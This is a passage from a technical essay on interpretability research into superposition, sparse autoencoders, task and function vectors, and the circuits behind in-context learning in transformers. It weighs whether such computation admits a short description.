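Interference causes few errors when features are rarely active together. Suppose two features each occur on one input in a hundred, independently, and the network has a single dimension for both. If it stores only one of them, it loses the other on one input in a hundred. If it instead stores $f_1 - f_2$ and reads the first feature as the positive part and the second as the negative part, it is wrong only when both occur, on one input in ten thousand. This requires a nonlinear readout. According to a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, every linear readout of two features in one dimension leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

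Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training produces such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They cautioned that it was very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks.

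### How large the interference is

In high dimensions, even random directions barely overlap. The squared entries of a unit vector in $d$ dimensions add up to one, so each averages $1/d$. The dot product of two random unit vectors behaves like a single entry, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt d$. With $d = 4096$, the width of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B, one active feature disturbs the reading of another by about $1/64 \approx 0.016$. Forty active features disturb it by about $\sqrt{40}/64 \approx 0.1$, because their random signs partly cancel. If the signs all agreed, the disturbance would be about 0.6.

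Suppose that a network stores a million features along random directions, that active features have strength 1, and that a component treats any reading above 0.5 as active. Treating the interference as normally distributed gives these figures:

| Active features | Typical interference | Inactive features wrongly read as active |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.10 | about 0.2 per input |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 700 per input |
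| 400 | 0.31 | about 55,000 per input |

So 4,096 dimensions can hold a million features if about forty are active at a time, but not if four hundred are. Training can also produce directions that interfere less than random ones.

The first row also shows why average error is a poor measure of faithfulness. Each reading is wrong about twice in ten million cases, yet roughly one input in five has at least one wrong reading. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives a much more extreme case, in which a layer's expected fraction of errors is below $10^{-21}$ but the layer still fails on most inputs.

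### Storing features and computing with them

A network can also compute new features from superposed ones, using neurons that each serve many computations. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) construct an MLP layer that takes $m$ features and determines, for every pair, whether both are active. The number of neurons grows only as $m^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. For a thousand features there are 499,500 pairs, while $1000^{2/3}$ is 100. Constants and logarithmic factors make the actual number of neurons larger, but every neuron must still work on many pairs at once.

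Computation makes an exact explanation harder. In storage, interference is a sum of overlaps that can be calculated from the feature directions and the active features. Computation passes that sum through a nonlinear function. For example, a neuron that computes $\max(0,\ a+b-1)$ outputs 1 if features $a$ and $b$ are both active and 0 otherwise. If only $a$ is active, interference of −0.1 leaves the output at 0, but interference of +0.1 raises it to 0.1. Whether an error survives therefore depends on everything else that is active, and the next layer computes with any error that remains. "This neuron detects $a$ and $b$ together" is a good approximate description, but an exact one would have to include all the other features.

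*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that the number of features a layer can compute grows more slowly than exponentially with its neurons, while the number it can merely store can grow exponentially. This limits how much superposed computation an explanation has to cover. Hänni and colleagues show that layers that correct accumulated errors can let a network emulate a much wider circuit through many layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks do something similar, each noisily simulating a larger network in which every feature has its own neuron and few neurons are connected. The larger network could have a much simpler description, as long as the permitted error $\varepsilon$ is large enough to cover the noise.

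### Several tasks in one prompt

In-context learning can make a model do several tasks at once. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, mixed demonstrations of different tasks in one prompt. In one set of four tasks, the model adds two numbers and gives the answer in digits, English, French or Spanish, depending on the task. The prompt contains twenty demonstrations of each task in random order and ends with a query such as "91 + 83 ->". On one such prompt, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%.

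Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on four sets of tasks, with 100 prompts per set. In every set, each model gave appreciable probability to the answers of at least two tasks, though not always to all of them. When the tasks were to output the first or last letter of a word, the last-letter answers got almost no probability. Training on mixtures of tasks isn't necessary for this behavior. A transformer with 86 million weights, trained only on prompts that each contained a single task, gave the answers of two tasks about 50% probability each when half of the demonstrations came from each task.

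The model produces these probabilities in one forward pass, so the vector at the final arrow has to support several answers at once. But four answers fit easily into thousands of dimensions without overlapping. Xiong and colleagues distinguish this "task superposition", which is visible in the output, from the superposition of features. They also prove that a seven-layer transformer can perform several tasks at once, and in their construction each task has its own attention heads. The experiment is good evidence that models compute several tasks in parallel, but not that the tasks share neurons or directions.

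A mixture of tasks may not need a much longer description than the tasks do separately. If a model averaged its predictions for the separate tasks, weighted by each task's share of the demonstrations, one formula would cover every mixture. The small model comes close to this, but the large ones favour some tasks over others, as in the 52% result. Xiong and colleagues inserted a weighted average of two task vectors into Llama-3 8B. The model again gave probability to both tasks' answers, but compared with real mixtures, it gave more to irrelevant answers and its output followed the weights less regularly. They conclude that averaging does not fully explain the effect.

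Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, find a similar sum over single demonstrations, mostly in Gemma 2-2B. They let the final position attend to one demonstration at a time and recorded the resulting function vector. A weighted sum of these vectors matched the vector from the whole prompt with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. The weight of each demonstration depends on the others in the prompt. When two thirds of the demonstrations fitted more than one task, the heads attended more to the unambiguous ones, and this difference grew when information could pass between demonstrations. So the rule for combining demonstrations is short, but a full account also has to explain how the model sets the weights.

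Demonstrations can also contradict each other. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) had four models infer the meaning of an unknown operator from solved arithmetic problems. If the operator means addition, a correct demonstration might be "3 ? 4 = 7" and a corrupted one "3 ? 4 = 12". A second task did the same with invented words. Corrupting a single demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58, and accuracy fell even when the other seven demonstrations were correct. When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, 81% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on the operator task followed the rule suggested by the corrupted demonstration.

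Jiao and colleagues used linear probes to read both rules separately from the activations of early and middle layers, so the model carries both through many layers. When they converted each layer's vector directly into token probabilities, neither rule had much probability until late in the network. With one corrupted demonstration, the last layer they show gave the correct rule 39% and the corrupted one 22%, compared with 53% and 0% on clean prompts.

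Jiao and colleagues also looked for the heads responsible. They picked early and middle heads that attend unevenly to the demonstrations and react strongly to corruption, and late heads whose support shifts towards the corrupted rule. Ablating five to ten heads of either kind raised accuracy on corrupted prompts by up to about 11% in relative terms, while ablating random heads lowered it. The largest gains were in Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen3-4B no gain reached 2%, so these heads account for only a small part of the errors in that model.

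### The argument from superposition, and sparse dictionaries

Superposition seems to explain why no short rule would describe how a network's parts depend on each other, which the opacity argument left unexplained. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and each pair overlaps by its own small amount. If every overlap can affect the computation, an exact description has to include them all, and no neuron or direction can be understood alone.

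However, the overlaps can all be computed from the directions. A million directions with 4,096 entries each take about 4 billion numbers, which is about a hundredth of the length of the list of overlaps but still half the number of weights in Llama 3.1 8B. A complete dictionary of features is therefore not a short description of a model, so the reply to the opacity argument has to be that any one task uses few of the features.

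Researchers look for such dictionaries with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained on a language model's activations. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$ and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

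The function $\sigma$ typically sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises a loss such as

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries, so the SAE learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions. These directions are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and researchers interpret each one by looking at the texts on which its entry in $f$ is large. For the label "bar" in the foo/bar prompt, they would hope to find a nonzero entry for the word itself, another for the unpleasant sentence before it, and few others.

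In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to Gemma-1 2B on simple tasks such as antonyms and translation. Ordinary SAE reconstructions of task vectors used more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and weakened the vectors' effect. So the researchers adjusted the features' weights to keep the effect with as few features as possible. This removed 50 to 80% of the active features across several models without weakening the effect.

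Two kinds of features stood out. Task-executing features are active just before the model performs a task. One for antonyms is active on "and" in "hot and cold", before "cold" appears. In prompts with demonstrations, 90% of these features' total activation falls on the arrows. Task-detecting features are active when a task has just been completed, and 97% of their activation falls on the outputs of the demonstrations. Ablating the detecting features while holding attention patterns fixed substantially reduced the activation of the corresponding executing features for all but two tasks.

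This resembles the circuit that Gao and Gao found in other models with other methods, in which the network combines an input with its label at the label's position and later collects the result at the final arrow. The agreement is encouraging because the SAE was not trained to find tasks, although Kharlapenko and colleagues selected the features by their effects on tasks.

To measure how much of the computation these features capture, Kharlapenko and colleagues kept a set of nodes and set the rest to zero. A node is one feature at one type of token, such as the arrows. On a scale from 0 (performance with every node removed) to 1 (the full model's performance), 500 nodes averaged 0.6. The directions of 500 features in this model take about a million numbers, compared with more than two billion weights in the whole model. But that count leaves out the attention and MLP computations that connect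 the features, and the nodes don't recover the remaining 40% of performance. The search also covered only layers 10 to 17 of 18, numbered from 0, because the earlier layers mostly process individual tokens and the method for estimating effects worked poorly there. Gao and Gao's account is also weakest in the early layers.

### What reconstruction leaves out

A defender of the opacity argument can reply that the SAE's error, $x - \hat x$, may contain exactly what is hard to describe briefly. The error is large enough for this to matter. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that replacing activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million entries reduced its text prediction to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. This figure is for text in general, and the loss for in-context learning could be larger or smaller.

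However, the error has some structure. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector. The other half worsens the model's predictions in proportion to its size. It seems to contain fewer features that a better SAE could learn than the predictable half does, so larger dictionaries alone may not remove it. This limitation of SAEs supports irreducibility only if no other kind of description accounts for the remainder better.

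Even a small reconstruction error wouldn't show that the network computes with an SAE's features, because an SAE can rebuild an activation from directions that the network doesn't use. The survey by Shi and colleagues cites an experiment with SAEs whose directions were kept close to their random starting values during training. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. To show that a feature is part of the computation, researchers have to intervene on it, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did.

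### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Describing the computation in the model's own neurons avoids reconstruction error. Many researchers had assumed that circuits made of neurons would be far too large, because superposition spreads each feature over many neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that this impression came partly from poor measurements, because earlier comparisons used the output of the MLP, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. When they used the neurons themselves, circuits became about a hundred times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's importance then made them about as small as circuits of SAE features.

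Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness when the researchers replaced the others with their average activations. Removing those 200 destroyed nearly all of the behaviour.

A full description also has to include the connections between neurons. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons and pruned the connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep just over 80% of the behaviour. They say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Grouping the neurons may help. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found 257 important neurons and sorted 23 of the clearest into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".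 Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases.

Sparse circuits of neurons are compatible with superposition. A neuron that helps to choose between "is" and "are" can have unrelated functions in other texts, and an explanation of verb agreement can omit those functions as long as they don't interfere. In in-context learning, however, attention heads have to carry information from the demonstrations to the query, and a circuit made only of MLP neurons doesn't explain how they do this. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred neurons, together with the heads that connect them, reproduce in-context learning as well as sparse circuits reproduce verb agreement.

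## Whether one vector can summarise the task

If everything a model learns from the demonstrations fits into one vector, then the model can do in-context learning by summarising the demonstrations in that vector and applying it to the query. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested whether language models work this way.

### Moving a task from one prompt to another

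Their procedure takes two runs of the model. For the task of naming an object's colour, it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the demonstrations and a dummy query, "Apple -> Red, Lime -> Green, Plum ->".
2. Record the residual-stream vector at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "Corn ->" with no demonstrations, and replace the vector at the arrow after layer $L$ with the task vector.
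4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the answer is "Yellow".

The dummy query ensures that the vector can't already contain the answer for corn. The second prompt has no demonstrations, so the later layers can't attend to them. Hendel and colleagues chose $L$ by trying different layers, and a layer near the middle worked best.

"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights on 18 simple tasks, such as translation and naming capitals. With a task vector in place of demonstrations, the models kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. With neither, they reached only 10 to 20%. When the vector conflicted with the demonstrations in the prompt, the model usually followed the vector. For example, given demonstrations of picking the last item in a list and a vector for picking the first, the model picked the first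 item 78% of the time.

In the same year, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from attention heads. They averaged each head's output at the final token over 100 prompts for a task, and ranked the heads by the shuffled-label test that Yin and Steinhardt later used. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs $\bar a_h^t$ of the top-ranked heads, a set $H$:

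$$v_t = \sum_{h\in H}\bar a_h^t$$

In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, the vector came from 10 of 448 heads. Adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, on prompts containing only a query, raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, a vector from 100 heads raised it from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the models answer correctly with ten demonstrations, so GPT-J with the vector still failed on more than 40% of the queries it could answer with demonstrations.

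The vectors also work in prompts that look nothing like a list of demonstrations. When Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to sentences such as 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J produced the antonym 68% of the time, compared with 0.3% without the vector.

### A compact state and the process around it

Hendel and colleagues express their picture as

$$T([S,x]) \approx f(x;\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

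where $T$ is the model, $S$ the demonstrations, $x$ the query and $\theta$ the task vector. $\mathcal{A}$ is the process that builds the vector, and $f$ is the decoder, the process that applies it to the query. Their experiments show that $\theta$ can often replace $S$. They acknowledge that they explain neither how the model forms the vector nor how it uses it.

A network's state can be summarised even if nobody understands the process that builds and uses the summary. Suppose a network has memorised a thousand unrelated lookup tables, and the demonstrations show which one to use. Ten bits are enough to identify the table, since $2^{10}=1024$, but the part of the network that decodes those bits has to contain all thousand tables. Similarly, a vector may specify that the task is to name a country's capital, but the model still has to store the fact that the capital of France is Paris.

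Even if the task fits into one vector, the model may not have compressed the demonstrations. A residual-stream vector in LLaMA-7B has 4,096 entries, which take up about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each. Ten demonstrations of four tokens each, from a vocabulary of 100,000, take up less than 700 bits, so the vector has room for many exact copies of them. Hendel and colleagues found that task vectors from different demonstrations of the same task are closer together than vectors from different tasks, which is better evidence for compression.

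The decoder also does a substantial part of the work. If a function vector simply raised the logits of suitable answers, it should work just as well near the end of the network, but Todd and colleagues found that it has almost no effect there. They also give a neat argument from antonyms. Suppose that adding a fixed vector $v$ to the vector for "big" gave the vector for "small". The same addition would have to turn "small" back into "big", so

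$$w_{\text{big}}+v=w_{\text{small}}, \qquad w_{\text{small}}+v=w_{\text{big}}$$

Adding the two equations gives $2v=0$, so no nonzero shift can map a word to its antonym and also map the antonym back to the word. Yet one function vector produces antonyms in both directions, so later layers must perform a computation that depends on the word.

A description of the decoder would be shorter if function vectors combined in a regular way, because a few parts could then account for many tasks. Todd and colleagues tried to build a vector for "name the capital of the last country in the list" from three others:

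$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

In GPT-J, the sum for capitals reached 60% accuracy, compared with 32% for ten demonstrations. But the corresponding sum for translating the last word into French reached only 6%, compared with 45% for demonstrations. In Llama 2 13B, the sum for capitals reached only 37%, against 86% for demonstrations. Some tasks split into reusable parts, but simple addition does not work for all tasks.

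### Three heads for adding a number

The most detailed account of what such a vector contains is in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (2025). Hu, Yin and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-instruct five demonstrations, such as "12 -> 29" and "40 -> 57", in which the output is the input plus a fixed number $k$, and they tested every $k$ from 1 to 30. The query alone gives no hint of $k$, whereas a query that names a country already suggests that the answer might be a capital.

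To find the heads that carry $k$, Hu and colleagues gave every head a coefficient between 0 and 1 and formed a weighted sum of the heads' average outputs. They then adjusted the coefficients to make this sum work as a function vector, while penalising their total size. Of the 1,024 heads, 33 kept a coefficient above 0.2. For most of the 33, the average output over all values of $k$ was enough, although it contains no information about the particular number. They suspect that these heads mainly convey the format, for example that the answer should be a number. Only three heads had to keep their $k$-specific outputs.

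| Source of the information about $k$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five demonstrations | 87% |
| Function vector from 33 heads | 85% |
| Same, but only three heads specific to $k$ | 79% |
| Same, with those three heads cut to six dimensions each | 76% |
| Five demonstrations, with the three heads ablated | 43% |

The six dimensions of each head follow waves that repeat as $k$ increases. Four dimensions, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 10, encode the last digit of $k$. A wave of period 2 distinguishes odd from even, and one of period 5 can give the remainder after division by 5. For $k=17$, which is odd and leaves a remainder of 2, the last digit can only be 7. The other two dimensions, with periods of 25 and 50, encode the rough size of $k$, which distinguishes 17 from 7 and 27.

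Hu and colleagues confirmed this by intervention. When they kept only the strongest head's four units dimensions, the model mostly got the last digit right, even when the answer as a whole was wrong. When they removed those dimensions, most wrong answers had a wrong last digit. The evidence for the weakest of the three heads was less clear.

So 18 numbers, six per head, can convey which of thirty tasks to perform, and a few waves approximate those numbers for every $k$. This is a much shorter description of the state than a separate 4,096-entry vector for each $k$. Any one of the heads also carries most of the information. Multiplying the strongest head's output by six, with the other heads' outputs averaged over $k$, gave 85% accuracy. In Gao and Gao's circuit, by contrast, three amplified readers could not replace the other seventeen.

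The result explains the ordinary forward pass less completely. Ablating the three heads halves the accuracy to 43%, which is still far above chance for thirty values of $k$, so other components must also carry information about $k$. The compression also works much worse in Qwen-2.5-7B. That model solves 91% of the problems from demonstrations, but a vector with three $k$-specific heads reaches only 29%, and a weighted sum over all heads reaches 61%. Two of its three heads lack the wave pattern. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen splits numbers into digits, while Llama has a single token for every number below 100.

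Hu and colleagues also traced part of how the model builds the vector. The three heads collect their information mainly from the outputs of the demonstrations, and each demonstration supplies the difference between its output and its input. This resembles the label slots that Gao and Gao found. When one output carries a stronger signal than usual, the others tend to carry a weaker one, which Hu and colleagues interpret as later demonstrations correcting the errors of earlier ones. This correlation can't show that the later demonstrations react to those errors.

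Research on ordinary addition offers a plausible candidate for the decoder. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add by combining rotations, like moving the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten positions, a 7 turns the hand by 252 degrees and a 5 by 180. The total of 432 is one full turn and 72 degrees, which is the position for 2, the last digit of 12. Hu and colleagues note the similarity to their own waves, but their account does not cover how the later layers combine $k$ with the query.

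### Where one vector falls short

One demonstration is enough to show that the task is to name capitals, but some rules only become clear from several. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA-7B label a string of letters 1 if it had more than five characters and 0 otherwise. The model needed more than seven demonstrations to exceed 80% accuracy. A task vector from the final position worked for capitals, but on this task it left the model's accuracy near chance (50%).

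They then tried copying activations from the answer positions of all the demonstrations. The run that received them had the same number of demonstrations, but with different inputs and random answers, so its own text gave no information about the rule. Copying the answer positions in the middle layers brought accuracy close to normal. On variants of the task the gains were smaller:

| Rule for answering 1 | Real demonstrations | Task vector from one prompt | Task vector averaged over prompts | All answer positions |
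|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than five letters, only a and b | 78% | 57% | 61% | 66% |
| More than five letters, any letters | 72% | 54% | 56% | 63% |
| Digit is at least 5 | 64% | 55% | 62% | 60% |
| Second number at least the first, 8 demonstrations | 57% | 50% | 51% | 53% |
| Second number at least the first, 16 demonstrations | 71% | 55% | 56% | 61% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model spreads the rule over the answer positions. The table mostly supports this, but an averaged task vector does slightly better on the digit task. The comparison is also biased towards the distributed vectors, since eight demonstrations provide eight vectors instead of one. Even the distributed vectors lose about half of the model's advantage over chance on the string tasks and the last task. All the results come from one model, released in 2023.

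The answer positions seem to contain more than a record of each string's length. Zheng and colleagues removed the directions that encode length from the vectors at these positions. Accuracy hardly changed when they did this in the middle layers, but it fell a lot when they did it in early layers.

These results are evidence against a single summary vector, but weak evidence for irreducibility. The rule about string length fits into one number, the threshold, so a compact summary exists even if the model doesn't store it in one place. A very simple process can also spread information over positions. For example, a one-line program that finds the most similar demonstration and copies its answer has to keep every demonstration, so its state grows with the prompt.

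Another limit may apply even when the vector does summarise the demonstrations. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the original ones. Wang and colleagues found that function vectors are approximately such sums. If the model then makes its prediction as linear attention does, by one gradient step, a single demonstration $(x_\theta, y_\theta)$ gives

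$$\hat y = y_\theta\,(x_\theta\cdot x_q)$$

The factor in brackets is a number, so every prediction is a multiple of the same vector $y_\theta$. Such a map is rank-one and can't swap two things. Let $(1,0)$ stand for lower case and $(0,1)$ for upper case, and let the task be to swap them. Two separate demonstrations specify the swap completely. Adding them gives one demonstration with $x_\theta=(1,1)$ and $y_\theta=(1,1)$, and the prediction is $(1,1)$ for both queries. Other weights don't help, because both predictions are still multiples of one vector.

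Dong and colleagues tested whether one vector can summarise a task by having LLaMA-7B change the case of letters. The model converted lower case to upper case with 100% accuracy when given ten demonstrations and 91% when given a task vector. For upper to lower case, the figures were 100% and 99%. When the task was to swap the case of any given letter, demonstrations still gave 100%, but the task vector gave only 55%. With the vector, the model produced the right letter but chose its case roughly at random. Two-way tasks with words are less informative because demonstrations also work less well on them. For translation in both directions between English and French, demonstrations gave 54% and the task vector 35%.

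The failure on letters is clear, but the explanation for it is doubtful. Taken literally, a rank-one map couldn't turn 26 lower-case letters into 26 different capitals either, yet the task vector does this well. The later layers must therefore also use the query's own vector, which the residual stream preserves. But adding that vector back makes a swap possible after all:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

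The first matrix leaves the query unchanged, the second is rank-one, and the result swaps the two cases. One vector can handle some two-way tasks, such as antonyms, where the vector reached 73% and demonstrations reached 83%. Dong and colleagues attribute this exception to antonyms being roughly each other's negatives, which their theory allows.

If one vector acts like one demonstration, several vectors should work better than one. Dong and colleagues gave Llama-13B four demonstrations and replaced the vectors at every arrow instead of only the last. This raised accuracy on two-way tasks from 70.4% to 72.5%, which is only weak support for the conjecture.

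### When training produces a task vector

Experiments on small transformers can show whether a model's summary of a task is scattered because of the task itself or because of how the model was trained. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained three-layer transformers on linear regression tasks, each defined by a hidden vector $w$ of six numbers. These numbers determine every answer, so they summarise the task completely, and they fit in the models' 64-entry residual stream.

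Even so, ordinary training produced only weak task vectors. Inserting one gave a squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions, but the models did somewhat better with demonstrations. The vectors contained information about particular inputs as well as the task. They appeared only when each output directly followed its input, and not when an extra token separated the two, like the arrow in prompts for language models. Dong and colleagues found task vectors at such tokens in small transformers, but those had linear attention and position information, which the three-layer models lacked.

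Among models with three to eight layers, the shallower models had the clearest task vectors. In the deeper models, information about the task seemed to spread across layers, perhaps because these models could work out the answer more directly without first storing a summary. The vectors were clearest at the number of demonstrations where accuracy was about to level off, and tended to become less distinct in longer prompts.

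Yang, Lin and colleagues then added a second training objective, which required the model to answer queries from a vector at a chosen layer without seeing the demonstrations. This made the task vectors almost as good as the demonstrations, while accuracy with demonstrations stayed about the same. The models could therefore do regression with the summary in one place, but ordinary training didn't reward them for keeping it there.

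## Mechanisms that change with the context

Yang, Lin and colleagues got small transformers to keep a task in one vector by changing only the training objective. In other experiments, changing the training data or the length of training makes a network use an entirely different mechanism for in-context learning. This bears on premise (2) of the opacity argument, that what a part does depends on the other parts and on the prompt. If "in-context learning" refers to many mechanisms, an explanation of one may not apply to the others.

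Variation in mechanism makes the description of a single network longer only if several mechanisms coexist in that network and the prompt determines which one is used. Two networks that work differently need separate descriptions, but each can still be short.

### Four ways to continue a sequence

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. A 10 × 10 table of transition probabilities defines a chain with ten states. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed collection of 4 to 2,048 such chains. The model has to predict each next state without a label identifying the chain, so every pair of neighbouring states serves as a demonstration.

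Take the sequence A B A B A C A B A, and suppose the model has stored two chains. In both, B and C always lead back to A. From A, one chain goes to B 90% of the time and to C 10%, and the other goes to each equally often. Park and colleagues describe four methods, which here give these predictions (without corrections for small samples):

| Method | What it takes from the sequence | Uses stored chains | Probability that B comes next |
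|---|---|---|---|
| Counting states | how often each state occurs | no | 33% |
| Counting transitions | what follows what | no | 75% |
| Recall by states | how often each state occurs | yes | 72% |
| Recall by transitions | what follows what | yes | 72% |

The recall methods average the stored chains' predictions of 90% and 50%, weighted by how well each chain fits the sequence. The methods agree here but would differ for chains with the same frequencies in a different order. Recall needs less evidence than counting because it only has to tell the stored chains apart, but it does badly on chains not in the training data.

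Park and colleagues found that a weighted average of the four methods reproduces each model's predictions almost perfectly:

$$p_{\text{model}} \approx \sum_a w_a\,p_a, \qquad w_a \ge 0, \quad \sum_a w_a = 1$$

They fitted the weights on training chains only, then used those weights to predict how well the model would do on new chains. The predictions held even where performance on new chains rose suddenly or got worse during training.

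The dominant method depended on the number of chains, the amount of training, the sequence length and the model's design. A model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it counted transitions. With two states instead of ten, models almost never counted transitions, even with 2,048 chains. Park and colleagues conclude that general claims about in-context learning may be impossible. Yet their formula, with only three free parameters per network, describes what the models predict in every setting they tried, though not how the models compute it.

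### The circuits behind the methods

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the computation in two-layer transformers on the same task. They replaced each connection's signal with its average, one connection at a time, and measured how much the predictions changed. They found four sparse circuits, one for each method. With minor alterations, models restricted to these circuits kept much of their performance.

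The circuit for counting transitions is an induction mechanism whose second attention layer averages over all the matches, which gives the observed transition frequencies.

Recall by transitions works differently. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda$. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and the last MLP combines the average with the current state $s_n$ to get the prediction:

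$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

The pair vector can't be the sum of one vector for each state, because the average of such sums would depend only on how often each state occurs and would lose the order of the states.

The average $\varphi_n$ is a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues copied it from a run on a sequence from chain B into a run on a sequence from chain A, the model predicted according to chain B's transition probabilities. Results from linear decoders suggest that the vector encodes which stored chain is likely rather than the transition counts.

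So the second attention layer may search for matches or average over everything, depending on which circuit the model has learned. Its job in one model may not be its job in another, but each job can be described in a line or two. Because the ten states are interchangeable, Gibson and colleagues were also able to build a transformer with only eight parameters to learn, not counting those for its positional preferences. It learned to count transitions, mostly through two parameters, with the same abrupt drop in loss. They trained this model separately, so it shows how few parameters the method needs but doesn't establish how many would be needed to describe the original network.

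### What selects a circuit during training

All the models begin by counting states. What happens next depends on the number of chains:

| Number of chains | Later course of training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The model changes to recall |
| About 94 to 7,000 | The model counts transitions, then changes to recall if training lasts long enough |
| More than about 7,000 | The model keeps counting transitions |

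Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between learning to count transitions and memorising the chains. The counting circuit takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorising takes longer when there are more. To test this, they slowed the learning of the counting circuit without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. Giving the last MLP the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold.

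Near the threshold, the outcome depends partly on chance. In 64 runs that used 94 chains and differed only in random seed, some models formed the counting circuit early and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps. We therefore can't determine which circuit such a model has from its training data alone, but we can by inspecting where its second attention layer attends.

The upper threshold seems to be a limit on storage. The time a model spends counting transitions before it changes to recall grows roughly as $(7000-K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains, so it is about four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000. The 7,000 is extrapolated, and a different method gave about 5,000. In a simplified version of the recall circuit, removing one hidden layer from the last MLP lowered the threshold tenfold, while the MLP that encodes the pairs had little effect.

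This explanation fits a rough count of what recall has to store. The probabilities in each row of a transition table add up to one, so a ten-state chain has 90 free numbers, and 7,000 chains have 630,000. A two-layer transformer of this width, with MLPs of the usual size, has only about 100,000 weights. The recall formula stays the same as the number of chains grows, but the tables it needs soon take up more space than the rest of the description.

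### In-context learning that fades

The change from counting to recall is an example of in-context learning that appears and then disappears. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had reported the same effect with images of handwritten characters. A 12-layer transformer saw eight labelled images and had to label a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy their label. Every character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise each character's label in its weights.

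Singh and colleagues distinguished the two strategies by testing the model on sequences with random labels, where only copying works. Accuracy rose well above chance, then declined as training continued, while the training loss kept falling. They ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, before accuracy peaked. Adding layers did not prevent the decline, and adding classes of characters only slowed it. Penalising large weights may prevent it.

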